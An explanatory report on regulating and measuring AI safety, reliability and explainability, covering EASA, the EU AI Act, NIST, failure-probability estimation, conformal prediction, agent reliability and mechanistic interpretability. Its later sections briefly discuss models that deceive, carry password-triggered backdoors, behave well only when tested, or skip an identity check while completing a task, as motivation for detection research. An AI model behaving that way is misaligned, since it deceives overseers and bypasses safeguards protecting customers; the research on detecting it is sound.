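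For the climb tool, EASA's approach seems more practical, because controllers can fall back on conventional conflict alerts. It is harder to apply where engineers chose machine learning because ordinary software couldn't do the job. For example, a camera system that recognises a runway may have no conventional equivalent to take over, in which case most of the risk comes from the unexplained model.

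### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies across industries and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It spreads the three properties over separate articles.

Article 9 is mainly about safety. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, so it uses evidence about reliability to manage risk.

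Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but sets no numerical threshold. The provider states its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. Article 13 also requires that the organisation using the system (the *deployer*) be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions have to describe the system's limits and, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output, which is a much weaker duty than having to explain every output.

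Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on certain high-risk systems ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A person refused a loan on the basis of a credit score could use this right. The lender has to answer even if it bought the scoring model from another company, so its answer may be limited by the information it received under Article 13. The right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. The patient whose pneumonia was missed would usually not have this right, because diagnostic software normally counts as high-risk under the rules on medical devices rather than Annex III.

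Under Article 9, providers must consider how the Act's requirements interact and find "an appropriate balance" in meeting them. Providers have to work out for themselves what balance is appropriate.

In June, the Council approved a law simplifying the EU's AI rules, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that the law took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems on the Annex III list, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed requirements, and its original date was 2 August 2026. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it may have little practical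 effect until the rules it relies on apply.

The Act applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 9, 13 and 15. EASA proposes to do this through NPA 2025-07. Article 86 isn't among those requirements, so EASA doesn't have to give passengers a right to an explanation.

### NIST's framework

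NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework makes "valid and reliable" the base for its other characteristics of trustworthy AI, on the reasoning that a system which doesn't do its job can't be trustworthy in any other way. Safety and "explainable and interpretable" are on the same level above that base, along with security, privacy and fairness. Accountability and transparency relate to all the other characteristics.

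NIST acknowledges that a more accurate model may be harder to interpret, and that one that is easier to interpret may reveal more about the people in its data. It expects organisations to weigh such trade-offs in context. It says that measurements can show how large a trade-off is, but that what to do about it depends on the values at stake. The organisation should be open about its choice and able to justify it. The framework also lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

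### One tool under three frameworks

Suppose the supplier sells the version of the climb tool that recommends a height. The table lists the main requirements that would apply under each framework. Those under the AI Act would apply to the supplier through EASA's rules.

| For whom | EASA's guidance | AI Act | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Representative data, tests of performance and robustness, a search for bias and unintended behaviour | Tests against thresholds fixed beforehand, appropriate accuracy and robustness | Evidence that the tool is valid and reliable, with its limits documented |
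| Controllers | An explanation they can understand in time to use it | Instructions giving accuracy and limits, and output they can interpret | Output interpreted in its context |
| The authority | A safety assessment, documented explanation methods, and reasons for adding or omitting a backup | Technical documentation | Nothing to submit, as the framework is voluntary |
| Investigators | Recorded inputs, outputs and interactions with the controller | Automatic logs | A documented process for tracking incidents |
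| Passengers | Protection through the safety and ethics assessments, but no explanation | No right under Article 86 | A way to report problems and appeal outcomes |

Engineers and controllers do fairly well under all three. Passengers get much less, and they are not among the four groups that EASA says need explanations (those who develop, approve, use and investigate systems). For this tool the omission may not matter much, because a passenger wants the aircraft kept apart and has no individual decision to contest. It would matter a great deal for a loan applicant, who needs to know what to challenge and could not learn that from a lender's crash-proof log.

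### What common rules gain

The best argument for common rules is that specialists can overlook issues outside their field. A team of machine-learning engineers could produce an excellent accuracy figure and not think about recordings until after the first incident. Human-factors specialists might design a good display without noticing that the training data came from a single airport. If the rules cover both recordings and training data, someone at the authority will ask about them.

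Shared rules can also save repeated work. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that it intends to amend, from drones to ground handling. Writing the general requirements once and adapting them is much easier than writing them 17 times. A supplier might also be able to use one set of evidence for aviation law and the AI Act. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, link EASA's ethics objectives to the Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. The accuracy figure for the climb tool could then support the safety assessment, appear in the controller's instructions and give the authority something to check in service, all in one audit. For now this is mostly a prospect, because EASA's rules aren't final and the Act's high-risk duties don't yet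 apply.

EASA (2026) says its themes are most useful when considered together, "rather than as separate checklists". For instance, it suggests that authorities ask how the supplier's test evidence connects to the safety assessment.

### How much explanation is worth how many errors

A problem arises when the supplier has to choose between two acceptable versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that version A recommends an unsafe height once in 10,000 times and gives a one-line reason. Version B does so three times in 10,000 but displays its assumed climb rate, which makes a bad recommendation easier to spot. Both have a declared accuracy, an explanation and a safety assessment, so an authority could reasonably find that either meets every requirement.

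If p is the chance of an unsafe recommendation and c is the share of them that controllers catch, the chance that one gets through is:

p × (1 − c)

If controllers catch 20% of version A's mistakes, 0.8 mistakes get through in every 10,000 recommendations. If they catch 80% of version B's, 0.6 get through, so version B is safer despite being less accurate. But if they catch 60% of version B's, 1.2 get through and version A is safer. The two are equally safe when controllers catch about 73% of version B's mistakes. This calculation is simplified, since it ignores the good recommendations that controllers wrongly reject.

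Neither NIST's advice to weigh trade-offs in context nor the Act's "appropriate balance" would lead the supplier to look for that 73%. EASA comes closer, because it specifies which gaps a backup may fill, but it only asks that the protection be in proportion to the remaining risk or uncertainty. It applies a similar idea to AI tools that approved aviation organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently checks a tool's output, EASA suggests that the tool may not need qualification, the formal process of showing it is fit to rely on. That rule is clear when the checking is complete, but less so when a controller catches only 60% or 80% of the mistakes.

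Regulators have a decent reason for leaving out a fixed exchange rate. The 73% depends on these two versions and these controllers, and it could be different in a busy control room at night than in a quiet one, so any single figure for all of aviation would be arbitrary. A rule could still require the supplier to estimate c and show how the choice of version depends on it, rather than just provide an explanation.

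Unsafe recommendations are so rare that, to estimate c, the supplier would have to plant them in a simulator and see how many the controllers catch. But controllers who meet one every half hour will probably check more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift, when they might go months without seeing one.

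## The view that failure probability is the common measure

The comparison of the two climb tools depended on one number, the chance that an unsafe recommendation gets past the controller. Many reliability engineers would start from a number like this. They see a safety claim as a claim about the probability of failures that can hurt somebody, so the statistics that support a reliability claim can also support a safety claim. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) write in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that reliability claims concern the probability of failures, that safety claims concern failures relevant to safety, and that the two don't require different statistical reasoning.

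For example, a program that recognises traffic lights can classify a red light as green or a green light as red. Both are failures, but only the first is critical for safety. An engineer with a good method for estimating error rates can apply it to all errors to assess reliability, or only to red lights classified as green to assess safety.

The approach gives engineers a figure they can compare with a target, and later experience can prove the figure wrong. However, it leaves out harm that occurs while every component works as specified, and someone has to decide beforehand which failures matter.

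### From a hazard to a target

Dong and colleagues make that decision with two older methods from safety engineering. Their main example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and other equipment. In a *hazard and operability study*, a team examines the information passing between the robot's parts and asks what would happen if each item were late, wrong or missing. For instance, if the object detector sends the path planner the wrong label, the robot may come too close to a pipeline or hit it.

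A *fault tree* then shows which combinations of component failures would lead to the accident. Suppose the robot hits a pipeline only if the classifier mislabels it and the acoustic guidance also fails. To use invented numbers, the guidance fails 1 time in 100, and the operator will tolerate 1 collision in 10,000 encounters. If the two fail independently, the classifier may mislabel at most 1 pipeline in 100, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

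The statistics can't determine the tolerable figure of 1 in 10,000. Dong and colleagues suggest basing it on how well human divers and remote operators do the same job, much as other researchers compare self-driving cars with human drivers. They note that such records may be lacking for underwater work. They don't set an overall target for the robot.

### Adding up the cells

Once there is a target for the classifier, the engineers need to estimate how often it actually fails. Dong and colleagues propose a Reliability Assessment Model that estimates the probability of mislabelling the next random input. It divides the possible inputs into regions called *cells* and combines two numbers for each cell:

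failure probability = Σ (frequency of cell × error rate in cell)

The frequencies come from the operational profile. Suppose the robot works in three kinds of water, and that the murkiest kind later becomes more common. The figures are again invented:

| Water | Frequency | Error rate | Product | New frequency | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.60 | 0.0006 |
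| Cloudy | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Very murky | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.15 | 0.0300 |
| Total | 1.00 | | **0.0132** | 1.00 | **0.0331** |

The failure probability rises from 1.32% to 3.31%, about 2.5 times as high, although nobody has touched the model.

Suppose a person watches the robot's video and corrects its mistakes in clear and cloudy water, but can't see enough to help in very murky water. Only the errors in the third cell are then hazardous, and their probability triples from 0.01 to 0.03. The engineer gets both results from the same table, which is the best argument for a common measure.

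The table also shows where a bad estimate would matter most. If the engineers misjudge the frequency of very murky water by one percentage point, the product for that row changes by 0.002. The same mistake about clear water changes its row by only 0.00001. Unfortunately, engineers usually have the least data on rare and difficult conditions.

### Estimating the two numbers

In practice the cells are much smaller than a category like "cloudy water". Dong and colleagues rely on other researchers' observation that, in image datasets, pictures of different things differ by at least some minimum amount. If a cell is smaller than that, everything in it should have the same true label. In their simplest demonstration, each input is a point on a square with sides of length 1 and belongs to one of two classes. They estimated the separation between the classes at about 0.004 and divided the square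 into 62,500 cells of that width (250 × 250).

They estimate how often each cell occurs using *kernel density estimation*, which places a small hill over every recorded input and adds the hills together. A cell where the combined hills are high gets a high estimated frequency, even if no recorded input falls inside it.

To estimate the error rate, they draw random points from the cell, run the model on them and count the wrong answers, which requires knowing the true label. If the cell contains labelled data, they use that label. If the labels in a cell conflict, they cautiously set its error rate to 1. If the cell is empty, they treat the label the model gives most often as the true one. Finally, they multiply and add as in the table, and combine the uncertainty in the estimates into an upper bound.

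The vote is the weakest step. If every picture in an empty cell shows a gas tank but the model labels them all "oil barrel", then "oil barrel" wins the vote and the error rate comes out as zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote relies on a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions, and suggest that people might have to label the pictures there.

In the demonstration, the model mislabelled 1.8% of the test points, but the method puts its failure probability at only 0.49%. The two figures should roughly agree, because the method assumes that the data represent real use, which makes the test error itself an estimate of the failure probability. Dong and colleagues take the low error rates within cells to mean that the model is robust, but the vote would lower the method's estimate, and smoothing the frequencies may do so too.

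The reported 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899 is also puzzling. With an estimate of 0.004891 and a stated variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula gives about 0.0088. The reported bound would be right if 0.000004 were the standard deviation, so the column may just be mislabelled.

#### Images

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so it is impossible to check every cell. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image into a few numbers (eight for the underwater robot) and estimate the frequencies from those. They take a random sample of images, test the classifier on many slightly altered copies of each, and average the error rates, giving more weight to images with a higher estimated frequency.

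This weighting looks like a mistake if the images were collected as they would occur in use. Common images would already be common in the sample, so weighting them by frequency would count their frequency twice. In the invented example, a sample of 100 images would have 70 from clear water, 25 from cloudy water and 5 from very murky water. If the three kinds of water cover equally large ranges of images, weighting the images again by 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives a failure probability of about 0.003 instead of 0.0132. Dong and colleagues warn that constructing the sample this way can introduce bias, but they don't discuss this double counting.

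They are open about other assumptions:

- The data match real use. Developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of object instead.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell. Real variation, for example in lighting, may follow another pattern.
- The estimates for different cells are independent. They call this hard to justify, and for the frequencies it can't be strictly true, since they have to add up to 1.

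In their defence, they doubt that any equally rigorous method could work with weaker assumptions. They may be right, and engineers who report only test accuracy often make the first assumption without saying so.

### Two robots and a set of small pictures

Dong and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater robot and a real ground vehicle. The underwater robot had to recognise six objects in a virtual wave tank, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and the ground vehicle five kinds of traffic sign. For each robot, they compared a normally trained model with one that had *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool the model.

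Adversarial training made both models worse at ordinary detection. Average precision, an object-detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images for the underwater model and from 0.99 to 0.80 for the ground vehicle's model. The estimated failure probability still improved for the underwater robot. For the ground vehicle, Dong and colleagues concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability if it reduces accuracy too much. The measure therefore accounts for lost accuracy as well as gained robustness, which is a strength.

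Estimated failure probability can rank models differently from ordinary test error. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a normally trained network mislabelled 8.5% of test images and an adversarially trained one 16.3%. Their estimated failure probabilities were 31.5% and 9.7%, which reverses the order. These estimates came from altering the images at random, by up to a tenth of the range of each colour value. They are the better guide if the camera in use produces noise like that, but the ordinary test error may be better if the images vary mostly in lighting and viewpoint.

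Neither robot study compares the estimated failure probability with how often the robot mislabeled objects in new missions. The studies show that engineers can carry out the calculation on realistic systems, but don't establish that its results are accurate. They also cover only whether the robot names an object correctly. Dong and colleagues leave locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them to later work.

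### Readable rules with an error bound

Researchers connected with the Politecnico di Torino start from readable if-then rules and try to attach an error rate to them. *From Explainable to Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Narteni, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) includes an application to detecting physical fatigue. Fifteen people wore motion sensors during a three-hour simulation of industrial work and rated their exertion every ten minutes. A rule-based classifier recognised 95% of the cases without fatigue but missed 29% of those with it.

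Missing a tired worker is the more dangerous mistake. The team therefore took the two measurements that mattered most for detecting fatigue, one of the back's position and one of the wrist's movement, and adjusted their thresholds until no fatigued case counted as safe. The resulting short rule classes a worker as not fatigued if both measurements are below their thresholds. It recognised only 20% of the cases without fatigue, so an alarm based on it would go off most of the time for workers who weren't tired. The data also came from only 15 people, so the rule may still miss fatigue in someone new.

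Narteni later looked for a firmer guarantee in conformal prediction, the method that gives each case a set of plausible labels. Her score for how badly a label fits a case, called CONFIDERAI, depends on how far the case is from the edges of the rules that cover it, whether those rules overlap and how well each performs. If two cases are in the same position within their rules, the case covered by the stronger rule gets a better score for that rule's label.

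The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. Suppose the engineers have 99 cases with known labels and want an error rate of at most 5%. They calculate the score of each case's true label and use the 95th lowest score as the cut-off. If a new case comes from the same source, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the cut-off only if it has one of the five highest ranks, so the chance that the set leaves out the true label is 5%. This holds even if the rules are poor, but poor rules produce many sets that contain both labels and so give the user no information.

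#### An average, not a promise about each case

The 5% is an average over all the cases the system will meet, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of case. Suppose 90% of cases are easy, with an error rate of 2%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 32%. The average is 5% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%), so the guarantee holds, but someone who knows their case is hard faces a 32% risk of error. If hard cases become twice as common, the average rises to 8%, and the guarantee no longer applies because the mix of cases differs from the one used to set the cut-off. The calculation is the same as for the robot, with two cells instead of three.

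The overall error rate can also understate the risk for a user who acts only when the set contains a single label. Suppose a vehicle meets 1,000 situations with a 5% error rate, so about 50 sets leave out the true label. In 600 situations, the set contains both "collision" and "no collision", so it can't be wrong. The other 400 sets contain only "no collision", so they must include all the errors. A driver who relies on those 400 sets is therefore wrong about 12.5% of the time, even though the overall error rate is the promised 5%.

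Engineers can reduce both problems by setting separate cut-offs for different labels or kinds of case. To do this, they need enough known cases of each kind and must know in advance which kinds matter. The guarantee is still an average within each group.

Narteni calls reliability a prerequisite for safety, because a system that often errs or behaves unpredictably can't be considered safe. This is more cautious than claiming that one measure covers both. In her method, though, reliability and safety are closely connected, because a monitor could raise an alarm whenever the inputs leave the region that the rules define as safe.

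### Agents without an operational profile

All these calculations require some idea of what the system will encounter. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet apply to AI agents based on language models. An agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed operational profile. Its working conditions also keep changing with the software, data and users around it. It is even unclear what counts as failure, because an agent can complete a task correctly by unsafe means.

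They therefore propose twelve measures of behaviour across their four dimensions instead of one failure probability. Safety is one of the four, so it appears to be part of reliability, even though their overall score omits it. They warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well aware of its limits while pursuing goals that conflict with its user's intent.

Some of the measures differ sharply from a failure probability. For *outcome consistency*, the team runs each task five times and calculates

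(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. One that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. An engineer using the classical definition would give the last agent a reliability of zero.

Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent of how often the agent succeeds. They argue that if two agents have the same success rate, the one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage. This is reasonable, since an employer could avoid giving it those tasks. But a high score can't replace a low failure probability in a safety argument.

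They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant problems and 26 airline customer-service requests, after discarding 24 other requests that contained errors. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the period. Agents still gave different results on repeated runs of the same task, and rewording an instruction still disrupted many of them. Recent models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but on the assistant problems they had not become noticeably better at telling which of their attempts had failed.

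The newest models also broke fewer of the customer-service rules. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues count it as a limitation that another language model judged the violations. If its judgements are roughly right, safety improved but consistency barely did, and a single average would have hidden the difference.

One of their examples is hard to reconcile with the view that safety failures are a subset of failures. An airline agent correctly changes a customer's booking but skips the identity check. The customer is genuine, so the task succeeds and nobody is harmed, but a fraudster could have changed the booking in the same way. If only unsuccessful tasks count as failures, the failure rate doesn't include this run.

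Reliability engineers could fix this by counting any broken constraint as a failure. The same statistics would then also work for agents, if someone could supply the operational profile. The missing profile therefore seems a bigger obstacle than any difference in kind between safety and reliability.

### What explanation contributes

The cell-by-cell calculation uses only the model's inputs, its outputs and the true labels, so it doesn't need an explanation. Dong and colleagues leave a place for interpretability in their wider safety argument but don't develop it. They also applied the method to CORONET, a decision tree that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. People can often read a decision tree, but the method doesn't use this readability.

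None of the twelve agent measures assesses explanations either, and Rabanser and colleagues put transparency outside their scope. The language model that judges violations reads a full record of the agent's run, but it is used to find broken rules, not to explain why the agent broke them.

Explanation plays a larger part in the Turin work, where the rules both describe the model's decisions and supply the score for the error bound. The method therefore depends on the rules being short enough to follow, and Narteni acknowledges that they aren't always.

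An engineer who measures everything by failure probability could still value explanations for their effects. Suppose a heat map shows that the underwater classifier is reacting to the reflection of the robot's own lamp in very murky water. The engineers retrain the model, and new tests show that its error rate there has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1. At the original frequencies, the total failure probability falls from 0.0132 to 0.0082. The heat map led to this improvement, but the calculation has no separate term for the explanation.

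Explanations could be most useful in the empty cells, where labels come from a vote among the model's own predictions, so the calculation can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. An expert who finds the model's reasons odd can't tell how often it is wrong, but has grounds for asking someone to label those images.

This way of valuing explanations does not suit explanations that an organisation owes to a person. A lender whose model wrongly refuses 1 applicant in 1,000 may still have to explain a refusal, and reducing the rate to 1 in 10,000 would not remove that duty.

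## The view that understanding the mechanism would deliver all three

Engineers can calculate a model's failure probability from its inputs and outputs alone. Some researchers would rather study how the model computes those outputs. They argue that anyone who knew this exactly could explain the outputs, work out how often they are wrong and spot harmful ones before they occur.

This is true of a simple lending rule. Suppose the rule approves everyone who earns over £30,000 and hasn't defaulted on a loan in the past two years. A lender who reads it can tell a refused applicant exactly why they were refused. With data on who applies and who repays, the lender can also calculate how many approved borrowers will default. And the lender can see that the rule would approve someone who defaulted 25 months ago and has borrowed from six companies since, even if no such person has applied yet.

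A neural network contains no written rule, so researchers have to recover its mechanism from its *weights*, the numbers learned during training. They disagree about how much of the mechanism they can recover and how much they need.

### One cause behind three problems

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, traces many worries about language models to their opacity. A bank may be unable to use one for mortgage decisions because the law requires the bank to explain its decisions. Companies avoid using the models in other high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on their errors. Developers don't learn that a trick makes a model reveal dangerous information until somebody tries it. Amodei thinks all these problems would be much easier to deal with if developers could see how the models work.

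His long-term aim is a "brain scan" that is highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

Such a scan would be very useful, and researchers already test early versions on models with planted faults. But a scan that finds most faults doesn't limit what the remaining ones can do, so it wouldn't provide the firm limits on error that Amodei also wants. Setting those limits requires accounting for everything the model might do, including what might result from parts nobody has examined.

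The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that wants to prevent advanced AI from acting against its developers' intentions, is aiming for that fuller account. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing a mechanism can help estimate a probability. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, or one in a billion billion. Estimating this from the outputs alone would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about 3 million trials in total.

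The estimate depends as much on the three conditions being independent as on the conditions themselves. If the same unusual input tended to trigger all three, the probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times greater. A researcher who found every condition but misjudged how they were related could therefore get the probability badly wrong.

### Proving how often a small network is right

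In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to derive a guarantee from a mechanism, using a network small enough to check completely. The network takes a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It is a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The team trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and on average they were right for 99.92% of lists.

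The team then worked out how the networks do it. Each network gives every number in the list a share of its *attention* and copies the numbers towards its output in proportion to their shares. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets the most. In the list 5, 20, 23, 22, the 23 gets about 76% of the attention, the 22 gets 22%, the 20 gets 2% and the 5 gets almost none, so the network outputs 23.

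This account explains the outputs and suggests where errors might occur. The weights show that copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6, so the network may go wrong on lists that contain nothing larger, which make up about 0.01% of all lists. The account also implies that the order of the list hardly matters. When the team removed the part of the attention that depends on position, average accuracy stayed almost the same, at 99.93%.

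#### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

The guarantee takes the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". To prove it, Gross and colleagues calculate b from the network's weights and give a mathematical argument that the calculation can never produce a figure above the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measure the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic in the calculation.

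The longest proof runs the network on all 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible lists. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network, but it would be impractical for anything much bigger. If the list had ten numbers instead of four, the proof would have to check more than a billion billion lists.

A shorter proof uses the way attention mixes the numbers. The network makes its prediction from the last position in the list, so the number there has a special role. Take the list 5, 20, 23, 22 again. If the network gets the answer right on every list that combines 23 and a final 22 with only 5s or only 20s, it also gets the answer right when the 5s and 20s are mixed. The team therefore only had to check lists with at most three different numbers, and assumed the least favourable order for each.

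The shortest proofs rely on the whole account. For instance, attention depends very little on the last number, so the team could group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst one in the group. They tried 102 proof strategies in all, including these:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
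| Group the much smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder arithmetic for adding components | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A crude approximation of a component that barely affects the output | 2 million | 0.0003% |

Random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so the last guarantee is worthless. Even the second guarantee is weak by the standards of safety engineering. The networks err on 0.08% of lists, but the proof guarantees only that they err on no more than 4.7%, almost 60 times as many.

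These proofs have a great advantage over most explanations, because researchers who misunderstand the network get a lower guarantee but never a false one. A flawed ventilator model, by contrast, might still have produced a sensible-looking ranking of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade other explanations, because a simple and accurate account should lead to a high guarantee through a short proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among short proofs of the same kind, networks that matched the simple account more closely usually had higher guarantees.

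#### The parts nobody can explain

The guarantee falls so quickly because the team has to assume the worst about anything a proof leaves out. This can weaken the guarantee even for simple addition. Suppose a network's score for the right answer is the sum of two components. For some inputs the first contributes 0 and the second 10, and for the others it is the reverse, so the total is always 10. A proof that uses the lowest value of each component separately can guarantee only a total of 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by splitting a component into its average and the variation around it, which accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table.

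The harder problem is small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern anyone can find. If 100 of them each push a score up or down by 1 at random, together they typically shift it by about 10, because most cancel out. But if nobody can show that they cancel, the proof has to allow for a shift of 100. If the right answer leads by 50, the proof fails even though the network is almost always right.

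The attention weights posed a similar problem. Their main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a simple description leaves out very little. But the weights are the product of several smaller sets. When the team simplified each set separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, a researcher could understand everything interesting about a network and still be unable to prove much about it.

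They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst case. ARC, which funded the project, has been working on such estimates.

### Estimating outputs that sampling would miss

Testing a network on a few thousand random lists is enough to learn that it is right about 99.9% of the time, so no proof is needed for that. Understanding the mechanism would be most valuable for failures too rare to turn up in tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways to estimate probabilities this small from access to the model itself, instead of forecasting them statistically from test results as others do.

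They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random text, such as fragments of Python code or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. For each combination, they picked 256 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that the model would produce next with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could then use only about 65,000 runs. In that many runs, ordinary sampling would miss a one-in-a-million output 94% of the time, so a researcher who saw no cases couldn't tell whether the probability was one in a million or one in a billion.

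Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws prompts likely to trigger the rare output more often than they would normally occur, then corrects for the difference. Suppose only one prompt triggers the output, and it comes up once in a million draws. A researcher can instead draw it once in every ten trials and count each hit as 1/100,000. The average is then 1/10 × 1/100,000, which is the correct one in a million. To find prompts to draw more often, the first method estimates how much each token, taken separately, would raise the score of the target output. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations, such as two matching words at the end.

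The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity without looking for a prompt that triggers the output. In the better one, Wu and Hilton record the activity just before the output for many ordinary prompts and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,000 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. They then count how many of these would produce the target token. This works well only if the two parts are independent. The simpler method assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a bell curve.

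For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty for error is:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. This suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it.

Both versions of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. The bell-curve method was barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate, which is about what ordinary sampling could achieve. The first importance-sampling method did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because combinations of words matter more in larger models.

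Searching for triggers worked better than extrapolating from the model's internals, but this is only weak evidence against the view that understanding helps, because the extrapolation looked only at the last stage of the network and so used very little understanding. Wu and Hilton also point out that search can't work when triggers are practically impossible to find. They compare this with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output, although treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs. A model that misbehaved only when given a secret password would pose a similar problem.

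The study was limited to random text, with each token drawn separately, and to single-token outputs that a developer could easily filter out. Wu and Hilton say the behaviour people worry about is likely to involve long outputs or actions in the world.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, identify another problem. The penalty formula breaks down if an estimate is zero, as many were, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and a new method that reaches the rare output in stages. For example, it can reach a one-in-a-billion event through nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten.

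They tested it on the same kind of small models. When underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad, their method beat the older extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, so an engineer looking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer it.

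### ARC's programme since then

ARC has since moved from language models to simpler networks and a more precise goal. Its *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a *mechanistic* algorithm, one that works from a network's structure, can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, the algorithm should take about as much computing time and satisfy:

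(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output

The algorithm uses an explanation of the network's structure, which can be about as long as the network's list of weights. To prevent the explanation from simply containing the answer, ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average across many randomly chosen questions. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

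ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs, and the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0. Sampling would put the average output at 1. ARC wants its algorithm to count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, which makes the estimate practically zero. This seems perverse for an ordinary network, but it makes more sense for a model that can detect when developers are testing it, because it could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

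#### Results on random networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports the clearest success so far, on simple, untrained networks with random weights. ARC's method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates the approximate averages, spreads and correlations of the values in the first layer. It uses those to calculate the same statistics for the next layer, and so on to the output, without running the network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes the general approach as alternating between an exact step and a simplification that keeps the calculation from becoming too large.

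For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 30% with the same amount of arithmetic as 10,000 sampling runs.

However, it often took longer than sampling in practice, because ARC hadn't optimised it for real hardware. Its advantage also shrinks as networks get deeper. Most importantly, it doesn't yet work on trained networks, because some of the statistics it ignores can become important during training. ARC hopes to solve this by updating the explanation at every step of training. In 2025 it reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained.

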